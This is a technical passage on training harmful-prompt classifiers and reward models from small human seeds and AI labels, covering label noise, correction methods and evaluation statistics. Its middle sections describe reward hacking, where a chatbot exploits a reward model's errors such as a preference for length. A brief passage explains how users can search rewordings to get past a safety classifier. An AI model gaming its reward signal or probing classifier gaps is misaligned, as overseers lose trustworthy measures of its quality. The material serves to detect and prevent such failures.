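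The table also assumes perfect human labels, and the case for AI labels is stronger when annotators are inconsistent. If 20% of the 200 human labels are wrong at random, they are worth only 72 correct ones. The excess error then rises to 23.6%, and AI labels do better even with up to 22.7% systematic error.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares human and AI labels as research data, not as training data for classifiers. It reports that even 100 human annotations outperform AI labels on the risk of a Type I error, and that 1,000 outperform them on its overall measure of risk. In a Type I error, a researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist, for example that one party's speeches are more hostile than another's. With 100 human labels, the margin of error is wide, so the researcher usually finds no significant effect. A very large set of AI labels with a slight bias gives a narrow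 margin around the wrong value, which can make a nonexistent effect look significant. A classifier trained on 100 labels must score every text and can't return an inconclusive result, so the paper's finding does not show that 100 human labels would train a better classifier than AI labels would.

### Students trained on AI labels

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small model, on human labels and on labels from two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The four datasets cover film reviews (IMDB), product categories (Ecommerce), political positions in manifestos, and hateful or offensive tweets (Toxic). They also tried two ways to correct the 7B model's labels. One used human labels for the examples with the most uncertain predictions. The other prompted the labeller several times with different examples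 and used human labels wherever its answer changed. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | IMDB | Ecommerce | Manifestos | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| 3B labeller | 93.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 86.9% |
| 7B labeller | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| 7B, changing labels replaced | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

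On film reviews, training on AI labels instead of human ones lowered accuracy by less than a point. The losses were larger on the other tasks, and on Toxic, the dataset closest to safety classification, the larger labeller produced the worse student. F1 averaged over the classes fell further on Toxic than accuracy did, from 75.2% with human labels to 56.5% with the 7B model's labels. Lu and Smith examined the errors and found that both the labellers and their students did badly on the rarer classes. As the training set grew, the students' accuracy also stopped improving earlier than it did with human labels, as would be expected if systematic labelling errors put a floor under the students' error rate.

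AI labels also made the students' predictions vary more between runs. On the manifestos, 82% of test predictions were the same in all five runs with human labels, 50% with the 3B model's labels and 30% with the 7B model's. Two students trained on the same AI labels could therefore have similar accuracy but give many users different verdicts.

Lu and Smith state that the repairs closed only 60–75% of the gap to human labels. Their results roughly support this for the second repair, which recovered 57–84% of the lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. The first repair, replacing the uncertain labels, lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, although it raised F1 on two of those. The labeller's confidence was evidently a poor guide to which labels were wrong. Both repairs use human labels, and the second also multiplies the cost of AI labelling by the number of prompts.

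These experiments compare equal numbers of human and AI labels. They measure how much worse an AI label is than a human one, but they don't show whether a developer with 200 human labels should prefer a much larger set of AI labels.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare random and systematic errors more directly in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They trained a BERT classifier to sort relationships between words in a sentence into nine classes, with about half of the training labels wrong.

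| Errors in the training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Random, spread evenly over the other classes | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| Random, always to a similar class | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Made by Llama-3-70B | 47.5% | 51.6% |

When the errors were spread evenly, the right label was still far more common than any single wrong one, and the student was 15 points more accurate than its labels. When every error went to one similar class, the right and wrong labels were equally common, and the student did worse than its labels. Llama's labels fell between these two cases, with accuracy that varied from class to class and a tendency to confuse related classes. Other language models made similar mistakes, so combining several labellers would probably have removed only some of the errors.

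A student can therefore outperform its labeller, but not reliably. A student trained on labels from Llama-3.1-70B reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for the labeller on the same task. On news topics, a student trained on Llama-3-70B's labels scored 71.2%, about 3 points below the labeller.

### When AI labels do better than human ones

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, found the opposite of Lu and Smith on a task where people rarely agree. The task is to recognise patterns of biased thinking, such as overgeneralisation, in messages to therapists. The two human annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the messages they both labelled. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label each message five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. Small models trained on these labels consistently had a higher F1 than models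 trained on the human labels.

But each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the models trained on GPT-4's labels only had to predict more of GPT-4's labels. Those labels are easier to predict because they are more consistent, whether or not they are correct. Sharma and colleagues call the results only indicative, and the experts they asked to compare the two sets of labels showed no clear preference.

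Repeating a labelling run detects random errors but not systematic ones. In one example from the paper, a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 labelled the message "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all five runs, while GPT-4o labelled it "no distortion" in all five, so at least one model was wrong every time.

The reward-model experiments described earlier are stronger evidence for AI labels, because people judged the results or supplied the test labels. Chatbots trained on AI labels were more often harmless, and coherence-based labels slightly outperformed single human labels. Both results fit the arithmetic above, since single judgements of similar responses contain many random errors.

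### Correcting noisy AI labels

If the developer can estimate how the labels go wrong, training can correct for some of the errors. Ye and colleagues' method, SiDyP, estimates how likely each class is given both the text and its noisy label:

P(true label | text) = Σ P(noisy label | text) × P(true label | noisy label, text)

An ordinary classifier trained on the AI labels predicts how the labeller would mark a prompt, and a second model estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful given each possible label. Suppose the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that the labeller would mark a prompt "harmful". The second model estimates that, among similar prompts, 60% of those marked "harmful" and 5% of those marked "harmless" really are harmful. The corrected probability that the prompt is harmful is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49, which is below 0.5, so the verdict changes to "harmless".

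The second model needs examples of true labels, which SiDyP has to infer:

1. Fine-tune the classifier on the AI labels and record how far each text lies from others with its label during training. Wrongly labelled texts tend to lie further away.
2. Set the most distant texts aside as doubtful.
3. Give every text a list of candidate labels, weighted by how common each label is among its nearest neighbours in the trusted set.
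4. Train the second model, a diffusion model that learns to recover a label from a noisy version of it, first on texts with one clear candidate and then on the rest.
5. During this training, raise the weight of a candidate whenever the model predicts it.

The method used no human labels, not even for validation. On average, it was more accurate than an ordinary BERT classifier by 7.2 points with labels from zero-shot prompts and 7.3 points with labels from prompts with examples. Most of the experiments behind these averages used the nine-class task, where about half of the labels were wrong. On the only two-class task, detecting claims in financial texts, the gains were 3.1 and 0.9 points. On news topics, the corrected student was still less accurate than the labeller.

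SiDyP relies on the cluster assumption, because it takes the true label from neighbouring texts. It can correct a programming question that the labeller marked as harmful by accident. But if the labeller marked all such questions as harmful, the neighbours have the same wrong label, and SiDyP will keep it.

*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to correct labels from other sources. Two small models learn from the noisy labels, and expectation-maximization (EM) separates the examples into a low-loss group, whose labels are probably correct, and a high-loss group. The language model then relabels many of the high-loss examples, with similar low-loss examples in its prompt. This method is less promising when the same language model wrote the original labels, since it will often repeat its mistakes.

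Asano and colleagues, whose method starts from a positive and a negative group of AI-labelled texts, correct the loss with some simple algebra. Let A be the average of any quantity over the group labelled "harmful", and B its average over the group labelled "harmless". If the groups have shares θ₁ and θ₂ of truly harmful prompts, the average over all truly harmful prompts is

H = [(1 − θ₁) × (−B) + (1 − θ₂) × A] / (θ₁ − θ₂)

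In the earlier example, about half of the labeller's "harmful" labels on the pool are right and almost all of the "harmless" labels are, so θ₁ is 0.5, θ₂ is close to 0, and H = 2A − B. If "exploit" occurs in 40% of the prompts labelled harmful and 2% of those labelled harmless, it should occur in 78% of the truly harmful prompts. The method applies the same calculation to the classifier's loss, does the equivalent for harmless prompts, and weights the two results by the base rate. The classifier can then learn from the two groups as if it had seen correct labels.

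The 40% is 776 of the 1,940 prompts labelled "harmful". The method assumes that wrongly labelled prompts are typical of their true class, but they are not if the word itself misled the labeller. All 776 could then be false alarms, in which case 0% of them would be truly harmful instead of 78%.

The subtraction can also make the estimated average loss negative, which a real average loss can't be, and a flexible model can overfit by pushing the estimate below zero. Asano and colleagues therefore turn negative estimates into small positive ones. Dividing by θ₁ − θ₂ also magnifies chance variation when the groups are similar. With shares of 0.55 and 0.45, H = 5.5A − 4.5B, so an error in A is multiplied by 5.5 and an error in B by 4.5. The method improved little on one task where the first AI labels were about 60% accurate, although it worked on another where they were about 55% accurate.

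The developer can't estimate the shares by having humans label a simple random sample of 50 prompts from its pool, because only about one of those prompts would come from the group labelled "harmful". The developer would have to sample each group separately.

### New kinds of request

A systematic error can do much more harm in use than in testing. Suppose the student flags every harmless question about computer security. If these questions make up 2% of traffic during testing, they add about 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate. If a university then adopts the service for a security course and their share rises to 20%, they add about 20 points. The guarantees for random errors don't cover this case either, because they apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

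If the pool contained no requests of a certain kind, the student has no labels for them. It applies what it learned from the most similar examples, including any mistakes the labeller made on those. Having the same labeller check a sample of the new requests may not reveal the problem, because the labeller may make the same mistakes on them.

Users can also search for the errors. If a classifier misses 3% of the rewordings of a forbidden request, and the misses are independent, someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. In reality the misses are related, so a user who finds one wording that works can try others like it, which makes the search easier.

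### Over-optimising a reward model

Training a chatbot against a reward model is an automated search of this kind. Suppose that people preferred longer answers in a seed where no answer exceeded 300 words, and that the reward model learned to add half a point for every 100 words. Up to 300 words, its score and the real quality rise together. Beyond that, readers get tired, but the reward model still scores a 1,000-word answer 3.5 points higher than a 300-word one. Training pushes the chatbot towards such long answers, and so causes a distribution shift towards the answers that the reward model misjudges most.

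Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label preference pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

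More labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. A developer with 200 preference pairs has far fewer than 2,000, which is another reason to start from an existing reward model.

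Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain in true reward over the original chatbot is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot's responses from the original ones. Either K or M can limit the improvement. While K is small, more optimisation helps. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain no further information about which responses are better, and more optimisation mainly exploits the reward model's errors.

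Because of the logarithm, extra labels have sharply diminishing returns. If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the maximum gain is 3.5σ with 200 comparisons and 4.8σ with 50,000, a 39% increase for 250 times as many labels.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of candidates. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

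When this method chooses among a large number N of responses, K is about log N − 1. The theory therefore implies that N should grow roughly in proportion to M, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can choose among about twice as many responses before over-optimisation begins. The theory doesn't give the right starting value of N, because p is unknown in practice.

The peaks still followed the curve closely when Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors. They drew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's actual preference. By the earlier arithmetic, that share of random flips would make 300,000 comparisons equivalent to about 32,000 error-free ones but would lower √log M only from 3.55 to 3.22, which helps to explain the result.

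Neither experiment included systematic errors in the labels, since the gold model that produced the labels also defined true quality. If a biased AI labeller produces the labels, adding comparisons brings the reward model closer to the labeller's preferences but doesn't close the gap between those and people's preferences. The smallest training set in the 2026 experiments covered just two prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results are weak evidence about training on 200 comparisons spread over 200 prompts.

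Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and others, who found the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation. They also cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced the problem. In one of these, Eisenstein and others concluded that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Like filters that compare several reward models, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

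## Using the seed to test and correct the result

The developer can use a human label to train a model, choose its settings or test it, but can rarely use the same label fairly for more than one of these. A model usually scores higher on the labels it was trained on than on new ones, and the same is true of labels used to choose its settings. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent mistakes. On 100 test prompts, the best of them would typically score about 91% by luck alone.

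Revising a policy or a labeller's instructions uses up labels too. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts it as tuning even to look quickly at some disagreements and then make a small change to the prompt.

### Dividing 200 labels

| Division | Labels for training | Labels for testing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for training | 200 | 0 | No evidence about new prompts |
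| Two halves | 100 | 100 | Weaker classifier, nothing left for tuning |
| Training, tuning and test sets | 120 (and 40 for tuning) | 40 | Only 20 harmful test prompts |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 160 in each round | 200, each once | Five training runs |

In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the 200 labels into five groups of 40, trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. Each round trains on only 160 labels, so the result probably slightly underestimates how well a final classifier trained on all 200 would perform. Any tuning must use only the 160 training labels of each round, for instance through a second, inner cross-validation.

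Cross-validation can easily give misleading results when training also uses the unlabeled pool. Pseudo-labels from a model trained on all 200 labels contain information about the test group, so the developer must repeat all of self-training in every round without the test group's labels. Near-identical prompts, such as several attempts by one user, should go in the same group.

With AI labels, the student doesn't need to train on the seed, so more of the seed can be kept for testing. If the developer has already used 100 labels to revise the policy, those can still train the seed-only baseline. In each of five rounds, the baseline trains on these 100 and on 80 of the 100 untouched labels, then classifies the prompts for the remaining 20, a different 20 each time. After five rounds, both the baseline and the student have classified the same 100 untouched prompts.

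### What a small test set can show

Suppose that a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful test prompts. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, puts its true recall between 83% and 94% with 95% confidence. For k successes in n trials, and z = 1.96, the interval is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

With 18 of 20, which is also 90%, the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

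Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which works poorly on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a classifier gets every answer right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 84%. Resampling the test set (bootstrapping) also gave intervals that were too narrow, and Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100 examples.

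The Wilson interval does not apply to F1 because F1 is not a simple proportion. For such measures, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by updating a prior distribution over the possible results with the test data.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

Two classifiers tested on the same prompts usually get mostly the same ones right. McNemar's test therefore uses only the prompts that exactly one of them got right. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being the one that got such a prompt right.

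Suppose the seed-only baseline gets 85 of 100 test prompts right and self-training gets 88.

| | Self-training right | Self-training wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 80 | 5 |
| Baseline wrong | 8 | 7 |

Only 13 prompts distinguish the two, and they split 8 to 5. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 58% of the time. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 42%. Both values are far above the usual 5% limit. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −4.5 to +10.4 points by the Bonett-Price method, which Arawjo recommends for such pairs.

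If the same proportions held in a larger test, the developer would need about 1,100 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result. On 100 prompts, a three-point gain could not reach significance even if self-training corrected three mistakes and introduced none.

### Verifying a low false-positive rate

To reach 50% precision on the pool at 90% recall, the classifier needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.9%. Even if it flags none of the seed's 100 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, which would reduce precision on the pool to 23%.

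If a classifier raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, the upper 95% limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. To get a limit of 0.9%, the developer would therefore need about 330 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. A good classifier may well fail that test, since at a true rate of 0.5% it would average 1.6 false alarms. With 1,600 harmless prompts, it would average eight, and eight false alarms also give an upper limit of 0.9%.

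The developer can run the classifier on 1,600 random prompts from the pool, about 99% of which are harmless, and have people read only the flagged ones. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, they would read about eight false alarms and 14 real violations. This check does not measure recall.

### Prediction-powered inference

AI labels on the pool can make an estimate more precise, and human labels can correct their bias. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the two in prediction-powered inference (PPI). Let y be the human label of a prompt, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and f the AI label. The estimate of the base rate is

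mean of f over the pool + mean of (y − f) over the human-labelled prompts

The same formula works for other averages, such as a classifier's error rate or the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins.

The correction requires the human-labelled prompts to be a random sample of the pool, which rules out the developer's balanced seed. The labeller with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% marks 1.94% of the pool as harmful. On the seed, it would mark 96 of the 200 prompts as harmful where people marked 100, a mean difference of +2 percentage points. Adding this difference to 1.94% would give a base rate of 3.94%, almost four times the true rate of 1%.

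Suppose people instead label 1,000 random prompts and find 10 harmful ones. The labeller marks 20 of the 1,000 as harmful, including nine of those 10. The mean difference is (10 − 20) / 1,000 = −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 1.94% − 1% = 0.94%.

This is close to the truth, but no more precise than the human labels alone. With n human-labelled prompts and N prompts in the pool, PPI beats the human labels alone when

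Var(y − f) / n + Var(f) / N < Var(y) / n

When the pool is large and violations are rare, this means the labeller must make fewer mistakes than there are violations. Here it made 12 mistakes (one miss and 11 false alarms) on a sample with 10 violations.

A later version, PPI++, gives the AI labels a weight λ:

mean of y + λ × (mean of f over the pool − mean of f over the human-labelled prompts)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. The best λ for this sample is about 0.44, which gives 1% + 0.44 × (1.94% − 2%) = 0.97%. The 95% interval is roughly 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 0.5% to 1.8% from the human labels alone.

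The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between human and AI labels. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combination is worth as

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In the example ρ² is 0.40, so the 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 1,650 human labels used alone. If the labeller's false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, they would match about 6,700. In large samples the best λ never makes the estimate worse, but the developer also has to estimate λ, and ten violations give little data for that. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels, but that rule is for scores that vary more than these. Here, 30 random prompts from the pool would usually contain no violations.

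An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, can use the balanced seed. It subtracts the labeller's false-positive rate from the share of the pool marked harmful, then divides the result by the labeller's recall minus its false-positive rate. With one false positive among the 100 harmless seed prompts, the estimated harmful share is (1.94 − 1) / (95 − 1) = 1.0%. With none it would be 2.0%, and with two it would be slightly negative, so the labeller's error on a single harmless prompt can determine whether the estimate is useful.

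### Correcting AI judges

Most recent applications of PPI concern AI judges, which grade the output of other models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested it on three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human choices per pair. They kept 10% of the human labels, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge every comparison, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. In several cases, the 90% interval from the raw AI judgements never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

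The correction removed the bias but probably saved no human labels. The usual formula gives intervals 24 to 26 points wide for the 41 to 49 human labels alone. The judges' error rates imply a ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.2, and Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect, but tests on its raw labels found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. Another example, with artificial data, compared two versions of a chatbot's instructions. The judge favoured long answers and scored the version with shorter answers 0.08 points lower out of 25. After a correction based on 15 human labels for each version,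 the version with shorter answers scored 1.43 points higher.

The developer also needs a separate correction for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, using a judge that was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on only one model can produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. The same can happen when the labeller that trained a student model also grades it.

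### Choosing the next labels

If the developer can afford 500 more labels, the best way to choose the prompts depends on whether the labels are for training or testing.

Random sampling gives a fair test without further calculation, but 500 random prompts would contain only about five violations.

Labelling prompts that score near the decision threshold can improve a classifier more per label than labelling other prompts. People can also label the cases where an AI labeller has low confidence. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) proposes this for customer-support requests. Neither approach finds mistakes made with high confidence, and testing the classifier on prompts selected in these ways would make it look much worse than it is.

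Another option is to have humans label prompts on which the labeller and the student disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is right on each prompt, so every human label exposes a mistake, though this method misses mistakes they share. Their accuracies on these prompts always average 50%, however accurate they are overall, so these labels cannot measure the accuracy of either on the pool.

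They are very efficient for comparing two classifiers, though, since McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the classifiers disagree. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 3,000 prompts in the pool, people label a random 200 of these, and the new classifier is right on 120. The new classifier is then right on an estimated 1,800 of the 3,000 and the old one on 1,200, a gain of 0.6 points over the whole pool. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would have a probability of only about 0.5%. The classifiers would have disagreed on only about six of 200 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool.

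Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and takes a chosen number of prompts from each. The classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 5,850 prompts. If people label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged prompts, they should find about 38 violations among the flagged ones, compared with five in a random sample of 500.

The raw share of violations, 38 out of 500, would put the base rate at 7.6%. To correct for the oversampling of flagged prompts, the developer weights each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each flagged prompt in the sample represents 5,850 / 250 = 23.4 prompts, and each unflagged one represents 94,150 / 250 = 377. The 38 violations, all of them flagged, then represent 889 prompts, a base rate of 0.89%. Weighting removes the bias, but a few heavily weighted prompts can make the result unstable. If people also found one violation among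 the unflagged prompts, the estimated base rate would rise to 1.27%, and the estimated recall would fall from 100% to 70%.

A daily system at Pinterest reduces this problem by varying the chance of selection smoothly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes how the system selects content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, while keeping a small chance of selecting everything else. For three kinds of violation, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with selection by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. A less accurate risk score widened the interval without biasing the estimate.

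*Active Testing* (2021) points out that selecting examples with the model's help does far more harm in testing than in training, so it weights the selected test examples. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to language models. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the weights with AI labels. Their method tends to select examples for which the AI labels are likely to give a poor estimate of the tested model's error. It gave reliable intervals with fewer human labels than existing methods on tabular data and images, but they did not test it on text.

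Weighting only works if every prompt has a known chance of selection above zero. A developer who labels only the 500 most suspicious prompts can train on them, but no weighting can make them a fair test. Most applications of PPI also assume that the choice of examples does not depend on earlier answers, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption for rankings of language models.

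### Did the pool or the AI labels help?

The developer can find out with the following procedure:

1. Set the test labels aside before revising the policy or training anything. Include some prompts from another source, such as a different product or a later month.
2. Train the best seed-only baseline available, for example a probe or LoRA, and spend as much effort on tuning it as on the other methods.
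3. Add one source at a time. Train one classifier with the seed and self-training on the pool, another with the seed and AI labels, and only then one with everything. Keep the starting model and the number of training steps the same.
4. Set every decision threshold so that each classifier flags the same share of random pool prompts, say 1%. This needs no labels, and it stops a classifier from looking better merely because it flags more.
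5. Choose the most promising version on the tuning labels, and compare only that one with the baseline on the untouched human labels, using a paired test.
6. Repeat the training with several draws of the seed, and look at the spread of the gains as well as their average.
7. Run the same comparison on the prompts from the other source, where the pool often did harm in the WildGuard experiments.

Repeating the comparison with different draws of the seed matters because McNemar's test compares only two trained classifiers, and another draw could change which one scores higher. If five draws give gains in F1 of 3, 1, −2, 4 and 2 points, the average gain is 1.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +4.5. When the draws come from only 200 labels, they share some of those labels, so even this interval is too narrow.

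Loog and colleagues could repeat their experiments 1,000 times because they drew small training sets from fully labelled data. They recommend comparing the loss on the test labels as well as the error rate. The loss reflects how confident each prediction was, so it can reveal a change before any predicted label changes. However, one of their methods, which adjusts the class averages to fit the overall average of the pool, improved the likelihood of the test data in all 24 experiments but clearly raised the error rate in at least three of the 16 that used the simpler classifier.

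### Checking a reward model after optimisation

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can't reveal over-optimisation, so a reward model needs a further test.

The developer can save the chatbot at several points during training and have each version answer the same 100 new prompts. People then compare each answer with the original chatbot's, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the reward model's score keeps rising while people's preference for the new answers levels off or falls, the developer should go back to an earlier version. Comparing the lengths of the answers may show what the chatbot has learned to exploit.

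With 100 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a confidence interval from 50% to 69%, so this test can detect only fairly large changes. An AI judge can extend the test to thousands of prompts if people label a random sample to correct for the judge's mistakes. They need to label a new sample for every version of the chatbot, since the judge may make different mistakes on the new version's answers.
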